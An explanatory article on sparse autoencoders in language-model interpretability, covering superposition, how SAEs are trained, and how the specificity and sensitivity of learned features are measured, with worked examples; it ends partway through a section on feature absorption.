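# Specificity and causal effect as tests of whether sparse features are real parts of a model's computation

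## What sparse features are and why they need testing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to split the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, into pieces that people can describe, called features. Each feature has a rule for when it fires and a direction it adds to the activity. Ideally, each feature matches a single concept, such as text in Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal steps.

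A finished set of features can look like a list of the model's parts without being one. Most of the evidence about whether the features are real parts comes from two tests. The specificity test checks whether a feature fires only when its concept is present, and the causal effect test checks whether changing the feature changes the output in a way that matches the concept.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

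A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In some layers the model applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, so it makes sense to call each position in those lists a neuron.

Most neurons in a language model respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and knowing that one of them fired reveals little about what the model is doing.

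The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this view, a network represents properties of its input as directions in activation space, and it represents more properties than the space has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Directions that aren't quite perpendicular interfere with one another, so when one property is present, others look slightly active too. If each property is rare, this interference stays low because few properties are present at once.

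Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in tiny networks that had to pass five properties of made-up data through two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

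*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. It places three colours in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Every mixture is then a point in the plane, but different mixtures can land on the same point. A dark red, made of one third red and nothing else, lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If mixtures of all three colours are ruled out, each point corresponds to only one mixture. The paper also proves that a simple readout can recover which properties are present, with high probability, when the directions are well spread and the number of active properties is at most of order d/log n (for n properties in d dimensions). The theorem assumes that the readout already has the right directions, whereas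 an SAE has to find them.

Nobody has established that large language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two unrelated contexts, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

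### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, we should be able to recover those directions from a large set of activations. The SAE is an attempt to do this with relatively little compute. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the version below to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models.

Take one activation x. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each feature i:

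fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The feature fires when x points far enough along wᵢ and stays at exactly zero otherwise. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions dᵢ of the features that fired, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

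The part it fails to rebuild, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term penalises each feature in proportion to how strongly it fires, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Penalising the *number* of active features would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, gradient descent can't use that penalty because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the relative weight of the two terms.

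The set of all features from one training run is called a dictionary, and the three colours can serve as a small one. In this example, the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, each offset is −0.1, and b is zero. The input to encode is x = (0.8, 0.1), which is close to red.

| Feature | w · x | With offset | f after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Green | −0.31 | −0.41 | 0 |
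| Blue | −0.49 | −0.59 | 0 |

The decoder returns 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0). The error is (0.1, 0.1), with squared length 0.02, so at λ = 0.2 the loss is 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16. Another code, with red at 0.86 and green at 0.12, would rebuild x almost perfectly, but its penalty alone is about 0.195, so red alone has the lower loss. At λ = 0.02, red plus green has the lower loss, at about 0.02 compared with 0.034 for red alone. Whether this activation "contains some green" therefore depends on λ, which someone chose before training.

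Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each of the three, an average of fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

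A person or a language model attaches a concept to a feature only afterwards, by looking at the texts on which the feature fires and proposing a description.

### What the training loss leaves out

The loss depends only on the layer's activation, its reconstruction and the feature values, not on the model's output or anything else computed after that layer. Training on the same activations would therefore produce the same SAE even if the rest of the model were deleted.

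A direction's size may not match its importance to the model's output. A direction that varies a lot from text to text gets a feature even if the later layers ignore it, because leaving it out would increase squared error, while a faint direction that the output depends on may not get one. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) add that a large enough dictionary could in principle give every datapoint its own feature. They worry that SAEs may learn more about the dataset than about the network's computation.

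The colour plane shows one way this can happen. Suppose the next layer has one neuron that responds to red and another to green, and that red and green nearly always appear together in the training text, in equal amounts. Their sum is (1/2, √3/2), a vector of length one. Coding it as red plus green incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "yellow" feature that points along the sum gives an equally good reconstruction with a penalty of only λ, so training will favour it. This feature describes the text accurately, but no part of the network uses yellow as a unit.

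Bricken and colleagues warned that features "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone". An activation reflects both the distribution of the text and what the earlier layers did to it, so a pattern among the features may come from either source. They also saw that downstream effects can serve as an independent check because they play no part in training the features. If a feature learned from activations alone also affects the output in a fitting way, it is hard to attribute that to the text.

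Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger dictionary learning algorithms because they feared that the stronger ones might extract structure that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the model's own layers, so it should have roughly the same power. This is a sensible precaution, but it only limits what an SAE can find and doesn't ensure that the SAE finds what the model uses.

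An exception is the "end to end" training that Braun and colleagues use for SAEs. They replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and penalise the difference between the new output probabilities and the old ones. This brings the output into the loss, which makes downstream effects a less independent check. It also means a reconstruction could lead to the right output by a different route through the later layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a second version they also penalise differences in the later layers' activations.

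Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are composed of features in some fundamental sense or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did find it suggestive that similar features appear in separately trained models.

### The claims researchers make for a feature

For each feature they studied closely, Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five claims:

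1. When the feature fires, the concept is usually present (specificity).
2. When the concept is present, the feature usually fires (sensitivity).
3. The feature causes appropriate behaviour downstream.
4. The feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. Dictionary learning on a different model finds a similar feature.

Specificity and sensitivity are easy to confuse. If a feature fires on 100 tokens and 90 of them are Arabic, its specificity for Arabic is 90%. If the text contains 300 Arabic tokens, its sensitivity is only 30%. Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity because it rules out the usual kind of polysemanticity, since a feature that fires only on one rare kind of text can't also fire on Korean and HTTP requests. The comparison with neurons guards against the possibility that the SAE merely reproduced a neuron that already responded to only one kind of text.

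The claim about a second model is harder to assess because the two models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting points. Finding a matching feature in both shows that the feature isn't an accident of one training run, but can't tell us whether it is part of the models' computation or only reflects patterns in the data.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues set out to show that, for each of their example features, the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. They had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously at scale. Arabic script is easy to find by its character codes, but no such rule picks out every discussion of brain science. In the paper's abstract, they write that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

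Papers also use "specificity" in different senses. In the Anthropic papers, it describes when a feature fires. Barez and colleagues use it to describe the effect of editing a feature, which should match the feature's concept and leave other behaviour unchanged. They recommend testing for it alongside necessity (whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses) and sufficiency (whether activating the feature alone produces the behaviour).

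### Four things "this feature is real" can mean

Someone who calls a feature real may have any of these statements in mind, and each commits them to more about the network than the one before:

- The feature's description predicts when it fires.
- Editing the feature changes the output in the matching way.
- The unedited model uses the feature to get from its input to its output.
- The feature is the right unit into which to divide the computation.

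Specificity and sensitivity test only how well the description fits the feature. Both compare the feature's firing with the text, so deleting the model's later layers would not change either score. The yellow feature could score well on both.

Researchers test what a feature does by ablation and steering. In ablation, they set the feature to zero or to its average value and measure how the model's predictions change. In steering, they set it to a chosen value, often a high one, and look at what the model then writes. Both tests measure effects beyond the layer where the SAE is applied, and a good description of the feature can't replace them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects. Editing a feature can also change the output coherently even though the feature activates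 on a mix of unrelated inputs.

It is harder to test whether the unedited model uses a feature, because all of these tests edit the model. Forcing a feature far above its normal range may affect later layers in a way that ordinary text never does. Edits that stay near normal operation are more informative, such as ablating the feature at the strength it has on real text, or patching, which copies part of the activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

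Even these tests can mislead. Ablating the yellow feature removes input from both the red neuron and the green neuron, so the output changes as the label "yellow" predicts, even though the network computes with red and green. An explanation has *mechanistic faithfulness* if it names steps that the unedited model takes, in addition to reproducing its outputs. The yellow feature passes both common tests, but an explanation based on it is not mechanistically faithful.

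No test of a single feature in isolation can settle whether it is the right unit. That requires comparing the dictionary with dictionaries of other sizes or from other training runs, with features from other models, and with entirely different ways of dividing the activation. It also requires measuring how well the whole dictionary can stand in for the layer. The mathematical version of the question is identifiability. Suppose that activations are sparse sums drawn from some true dictionary, plus noise. The true dictionary is identifiable if training is bound to recover it, apart from the order and scale of its entries. According to Barez and colleagues, classical theory guarantees this when the true directions are close enough to perpendicular. When the directions overlap heavily, several sparse codes can fit the same activation, and Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable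 in large language models.

All of this assumes that a true dictionary exists, and it is not obvious what would make one true. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third but advised against getting attached to it. Barez and colleagues define a feature more practically, as a structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. This definition includes both tests, and the yellow feature meets it.

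## How specificity is defined and measured

In symbols, the specificity test measures a conditional probability:

specificity = P(concept present | feature active)

To estimate a feature's specificity, researchers take a large sample of tokens, keep those on which the feature's activation is above zero, and count how many are instances of the concept. The result depends on the activation threshold, the text sampled, and the rule for deciding whether the concept is present.

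### The Arabic-script feature

The best-documented example is a feature that fires on Arabic script, which Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, but only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text. The ratio of these two shares, called the lift, is about 620. Lift is useful alongside specificity because some labels are true of nearly everything. The label "text" has a specificity of 100% for any feature of a language model, but a lift of only 1.

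The 81% is an average over firings of very different strengths:

| Firings counted | Share in Arabic script | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 25% | about 190 |
| All | 81% | about 620 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 |

When the feature is barely active, the text is Arabic only one time in four. Weak activations are still informative, because Arabic is 190 times as common among them as in the text overall.

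Specificity also depends on how common the concept is. The odds that a token is Arabic are about 4.3 (81 to 19) when the feature fires, compared with about 0.0013 for a random token. The ratio of these odds shows that the feature is about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on a non-Arabic one. If the text had a tenth as much Arabic and the feature fired at the same rates on Arabic and non-Arabic tokens, its specificity would fall from 81% to about 30%.

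### Deciding whether the concept is present

For concepts that a set of characters defines, Bricken and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio score. It compares how probable a string s would be if it came from the concept with how probable it is in the training text overall:

score = log( P(s | concept) / P(s) )

The estimate of P(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in s. For DNA sequences, P(s | DNA) is calculated by treating s as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Suppose a six-letter string consists of two tokens, each of which makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the training text. Then P(s | DNA) is (1/4)⁶, about 0.00024, and P(s) is 10⁻¹⁰, so the string is over two million times as probable under the DNA hypothesis. The calculation is simpler for Arabic, because Arabic characters have their own blocks of character codes. Since a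 feature may fire because of earlier tokens, each token is given the highest score of any string that ends at that token.

Such a score can misidentify the concept, which makes the measured specificity wrong too. The DNA score misses "TGG AGT" because of the space. In a sample of cases where the DNA feature and the score disagreed, Bricken and colleagues found that the feature was right in all but two. The score for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, is too broad because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature in the dictionary. The correlation between the base64 feature and its score is only 0.38, compared with 0.74 for Arabic. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mostly to the score.

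Templeton and colleagues studied features of Claude 3 Sonnet whose concepts no character rule can pick out. They wrote a rubric for how well a passage matches a feature's description and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, apply it to about 1,000 firings of each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Opus rated passages where a feature fired strongly as highly consistent with its description, and the ratings fell as the firings got weaker. The team had picked these four features for their straightforward descriptions, so the result doesn't extend to the typical feature. They also rated randomly chosen features and neurons, and found the features significantly more specific than the neurons.

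When a model judges specificity using a rubric, the score depends on how generous the model is. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for generating feature descriptions, uses a fairly strict rubric. The judging model may give the top mark for consistency only when nearly all the marked passages express the same clear, local property. The model is also warned against rewarding descriptions of a whole sentence's topic or vague descriptions such as "things" and "important words".

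### Why weak firings are less specific

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why specificity drops as firings get weaker:

- The model may use a feature's strength to represent how confident it is that the concept is present.
- The feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.
- The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly.
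- Features whose directions aren't quite perpendicular may interfere with one another.
- The description may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows up mainly at low strengths.

These explanations have different implications. If strength represents confidence, weak firings are part of how the feature normally works. If the SAE has separated features badly, the feature may not be the right unit. Bricken and colleagues raise a version of this concern, that a feature whose direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one could look consistent at high strengths and inconsistent at low ones. We can't distinguish these explanations from a plot of specificity against strength, since all of them predict the same downward slope.

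Both Anthropic teams argue that weak firings matter less because strong ones have larger effects on the output. This follows almost directly in a one-layer model, where the output scores depend almost linearly on each feature's strength. Bricken and colleagues concede that they have only heuristic arguments for deeper models. Templeton and colleagues add that setting weak firings to zero can improve specificity without increasing reconstruction error much. This is somewhat reassuring, but a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the output.

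The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most firings are weak. It points out that the text at a median firing of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric. Judging the published graph by eye, it estimates that the label fits fewer than 10% of the firings. A reader replies in the comments that firings should be weighted by strength. For example, suppose a feature fires 100 times at strength 8, always on its concept, and 900 times at strength 0.5, never on its concept. Its specificity is 10% by count but 64% when weighted by strength (800 out of 1,250).

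The appropriate figure depends on the use. Weighting by strength makes sense for explaining what contributes to an output. It doesn't help someone who wants an alarm to go off whenever a "code error" feature fires, which is the blog post's example. Most of the alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would reduce their number, but the alarm would then miss some real errors.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

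A dictionary can have millions of features, so researchers have automated writing and testing their descriptions. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a short description. A second model, or a fresh run of the first, then gets the description and new passages without their activations, and predicts where the feature fires. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activations.

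The prediction task has several versions. Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict the strength of each firing in 60 nine-token snippets per feature, then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection scoring, the model predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes fuzzing, in which some tokens are marked and the model judges whether every marked token fits the description. For a feature about American football positions, marking "tight end" would be correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches would not.

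In these tests, the description is the predictor and the feature's firing is the truth. The feature's specificity is therefore the description's *recall*, the share of firings on which the description fits. The feature's sensitivity is the description's *precision*, which is, among passages that fit the description, the share on which the feature fires.

### How a wrong description can score well

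People and language models tend to describe a feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that such descriptions can be badly misleading. They looked for the ten sentences in a dataset that most activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, these sentences followed a different pattern in each dataset. Those from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about events that began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

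In a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions in activation space, and 14% of random sets of ten sentences. Over the four datasets, each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues think these patterns arise partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a new dataset brings a new pattern. The study examined neurons, but for sparse features too, a pattern among the top examples is weak evidence for a description, and a second dataset is an easy way to check it.

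Sampling firings of every strength also helps. Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range of strengths into 11 equal intervals, and one author rated samples from the intervals without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The rubric covered how specific the description was and how consistent it was with the firings and with the feature's effect on the output. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and zero for neurons, and the team considered scores above 8 "quite interpretable". This is good evidence that features are more interpretable than neurons, but weaker evidence about the typical firing, because equal intervals give the few strong firings as much weight as the many weak ones.

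Held-out text doesn't solve the problem if it contains the same coincidences as the text used to write the description. Written reasoning is full of words like "wait", "but" and "let". A feature that fires on those words will fire mostly on reasoning, so "reasoning" will look like a specific and predictive label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features that earlier methods would select as reasoning features are responding to words like these.

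In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, researchers in one study took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text, sometimes with the words that usually precede them. They counted a feature as at least weakly token-driven if its average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Between 45% and 90% of the features met this threshold. The threshold is low, and a real reasoning feature might well respond slightly to "therefore". But in the main experiments, between 23 and 66 of each 100 features also met a much higher threshold of 0.8 standard deviations.

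Ma and colleagues looked more closely at 248 of the features that didn't react to inserted tokens. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what each feature might be detecting. It then tested the "reasoning" label by writing non-reasoning passages meant to activate the feature and paraphrasing reasoning passages so that the feature would stay inactive. A non-reasoning passage counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

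Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose an activation on reasoning text has two parts, each of size 1. The cue part lies along a single direction. The other part varies from passage to passage and is spread over 400 perpendicular directions, so it is only about 0.05 in each. If the dictionary has exactly these directions, the best sparse code shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero. At λ = 0.4, the cue survives with strength 0.8. The varying part's coefficients are mostly far below the cutoff of 0.2, and less than a ten-thousandth of its squared size survives. This calculation assumes a perfect dictionary and doesn't model SAE training, but it shows how sparsity can favour the simplest thing that goes along with a concept.

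The experiments tested single features chosen by comparing reasoning with other text. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features, so the results don't show that SAEs fail to find it. Specificity is a rate, and a deliberate search for counterexamples can't measure how often they occur in ordinary text. The search does show that "reasoning" is the wrong description of when these features fire, even if the label is usually right on the texts it was based on.

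### When many features share a description

An accurate description can fail to identify its feature because it also fits other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. McCann reanalysed the labels that experts had written for 722 features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and the average label supplied about 6.65, which leaves as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven features.

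These figures probably overstate how common collision is in a whole dictionary. The most frequent labels nearly all concern grammatical number or gender, so the experts had evidently sampled a small area heavily. Many of the features that share a label also come from different layers, and a model might usefully carry the same information through several layers. McCann accepts that some collisions may be harmless for this reason. But the experts qualified "plural nouns" in their notes with remarks such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages", which suggests that at least some of the features differed in ways the label left out.

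Features within one layer can also share a label. The 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has three features that fire on base64. One fires more on letters and another on digits. The third fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not see at first. All three fit the label "base64", so each could get a high specificity score under it.

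Ordinary detection scoring can't reveal this, because it compares a description only with the firings of its own feature. As McCann points out, two features with the same label that fire on the same test passages must get the same score. The comparison passages are also usually random, and random passages rarely contain base64, so the judging model can do well without any information about letters, digits or encoded text.

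### Testing against near misses

McCann proposes a remedy called discrimination scoring, which uses comparison passages that are hard to tell apart from those on which the target feature fires. The test first finds the features whose firing texts are most similar to the target's. For each of these neighbours, it pairs a passage on which only the target fires with one on which only the neighbour fires. A judging model given the target's description should rate the target's passage as the better match. With the description "base64", it could not tell the letter feature's passage from the digit feature's, and would be right about half the time. With "letters in base64", it should nearly always be right. McCann did not run this test, and estimates that it would take about 32 times as many calls to the judging model as a single detection score.

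Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, make a similar comparison. They had one language model describe features and another predict when they fire. The score is the chance that a passage where the feature fired is rated higher than one where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Randomly chosen features in Gemma-2-9B scored 0.833 against random passages. The score dropped to 0.675, losing nearly half its margin over guessing, when the comparison passages were ones where the feature did not fire but another with a similar decoder direction did. With the two language models' roles swapped, the score fell from 0.777 to 0.675. Scores fell in all eight models they tested, from a range of 0.72–0.83 to 0.64–0.71.

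So a good part of an ordinary detection score comes from recognising the group of similar features that a feature belongs to. The features themselves could still be specific despite the drop. Each description was a single sentence, and no sentence could reliably separate two near-duplicate features.

The comparison passages also have to suit the claim. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that a feature for a grammatical distinction should keep tracking it when the words change, whereas a feature for a word need not. They class selected examples of a feature firing as weak evidence for its label, and successful prediction on unseen passages as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, counterexamples and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.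 They note that some common interpretability scores are about as high for networks with random weights as for trained ones.

Counterexamples can improve a label as well as refute it. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The label "errors in code" fitted all these results, whereas "typos" would have wrongly included misspellings in English prose and left out bugs that involve no misspelling.

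### When only the label is at fault

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature, from earlier work on automated scoring, that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score for this feature, even though it covers every instance of the word. To see why, suppose that a sample of ten million tokens contains "stop" 1,000 times, that 50 of these follow "don't" or "can't", and that the feature fires on exactly those 50.

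| Label | Specificity | Lift | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 10,000 | 5% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100% | 200,000 | 100% |

Specificity can't separate the broad label from the narrow one, since every firing is on the word "stop". A detection test with 50 firings and 50 random passages can't either, because the random passages will rarely contain the word. If the random passages are replaced with other uses of "stop", a judging model given the broad label will mark all 100 passages as firings and be right about only half. With the narrow label, it can classify them all correctly.

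This feature follows a precise rule without exception, so the failed test doesn't show that it is unreliable. The right response is to narrow the label and test again, and to doubt the feature only if no reasonable label passes. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, overly broad labels are a more serious failure in larger SAEs, whose features are sparser and more specific.

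## How sensitivity is defined and why features miss their concept

Specificity starts from the tokens on which a feature fires. Sensitivity starts from the places where the concept occurs:

sensitivity = P(feature active | concept present)

A feature can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a company wants to flag harmful requests, and 1,000 of the 100,000 requests it receives are harmful. A feature labelled "harmful request" gives these (invented) counts:

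| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 200 | 2 | 202 |
| Feature silent | 800 | 98,998 | 99,798 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The feature's specificity is 200/202, or 99%, but its sensitivity is only 200/1,000, or 20%. Anyone who browsed its firings would see almost entirely harmful requests, and none of the 800 it missed. Overall accuracy also hides these misses, because it is 99.2% when nearly all requests are harmless.

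Bricken and colleagues prioritized specificity, which makes sense for ruling out polysemanticity, but a monitor that must not miss cases needs high sensitivity. Low sensitivity also limits what researchers can learn from a feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that if a harmful-request feature fails to activate on many harmful requests, studying it mainly shows how the model handles the ones that do activate it.

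### Gaps that other features fill

It is easy to find Arabic text on which the Arabic-script feature doesn't fire. In a sample of texts, it missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. The model splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The Arabic-script feature typically fires only on the second token, and a third feature fires on the first.

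Bricken and colleagues found a similar shortfall for Hebrew, where the correlation between the feature and a score for Hebrew script is 0.55. They suggest this is partly because a companion feature fires on the first piece of split characters. The DNA feature instead may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, perhaps because a few capital letters are weak evidence of DNA, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature.

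In the Arabic case, another feature in the dictionary represents the script at "al-". Someone who looked only at the main feature would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the script there.

### Searching real text for the concept

To measure sensitivity, researchers need instances of the concept that they found without looking at where the feature fires. For concepts that no character rule can identify, Templeton and colleagues saw two obstacles. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, for instance towards its most typical examples. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it should not fire on much of the text that fits the label.

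"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports only a basic check of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's sensitivity. The test inputs were the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Korean, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. The feature fired strongly, and in every example it had the highest average activation of any feature, so it responds to more than the English name. But the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about the easiest test possible, so the result is weak evidence that the feature fires on passing mentions of the bridge.

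Two months later, the team tried searching ordinary text (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for their relevance to each of the four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had studied, on a scale from 0 to 10. The advantage is that Claude only has to recognise the concept, not write examples of it in realistic proportions. A feature passed on a snippet if it fired on any token in it, which is a lenient standard.

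The search found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to draw a conclusion about its feature. The other three features usually did not fire, even on highly relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage on why axons fail to grow through scar tissue, and the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. Other features in the dictionary were more sensitive. One that seems to respond to the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that concept, though not on some with lower ratings.

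The labels are probably part of the problem. Many of the brain sciences feature's strongest examples are people chatting about neuroscience books and courses, so the label "brain sciences" may be much too broad. The team also found features that fill some of the gaps, such as one that fires very close to the word "brain", but they couldn't account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining interpretable features. They presented the work as preliminary.

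### Testing features on newly written text

Other researchers have a language model write the test passages. In *SAGE* (2025), a model writes sentences from a feature's description alone, and the score is the share of sentences in which the feature's activation exceeds half its highest value in the top examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of test, with ten sentences per feature. *FADE* (2025) tests whether passages written from the description activate the feature significantly more than other text does.

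A low score on these tests could be the fault of either the feature or its description. For example, if the "don't stop" feature had the overly broad label "stop", a model might write about bus stops and pit stops, and the feature would score low even though it never misses its own concept. The half-maximum threshold also counts moderate firings as misses.

Tian and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by leaving out the description. They show a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires, ask for ten similar passages, and record the share of these on which the feature fires at all. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

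They applied this method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new passages suited the features, annotators took 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature and compared them with real examples that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the real examples. Activating passages, mixed in as a control, got that rating 83% of the time, so the features were failing to fire on suitable text.

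Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, but only 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. The averages exclude features that fire fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often stop firing when the passages are shortened. These rules excluded 79% of features at the million-feature size, so the results describe fairly common features that don't depend on long contexts.

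The method also tests for less than a monitor needs. Suppose a "harmful request" feature fires only on requests about weapons. Its example passages will all be about weapons, and so will the new ones. The feature could score 100% while missing every request about fraud.

### Feature absorption

Some gaps come from the training loss. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe what happens when one concept implies another. For example, every "short" token begins with S, but so do many other tokens.

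Let **s** be the direction for "begins with S" and **t** the direction for whatever is particular to the word "short". Suppose they are perpendicular and each has length one. The activation on "short" is then **s** + **t**. On other S-words, the activation contains **s** but not **t**.

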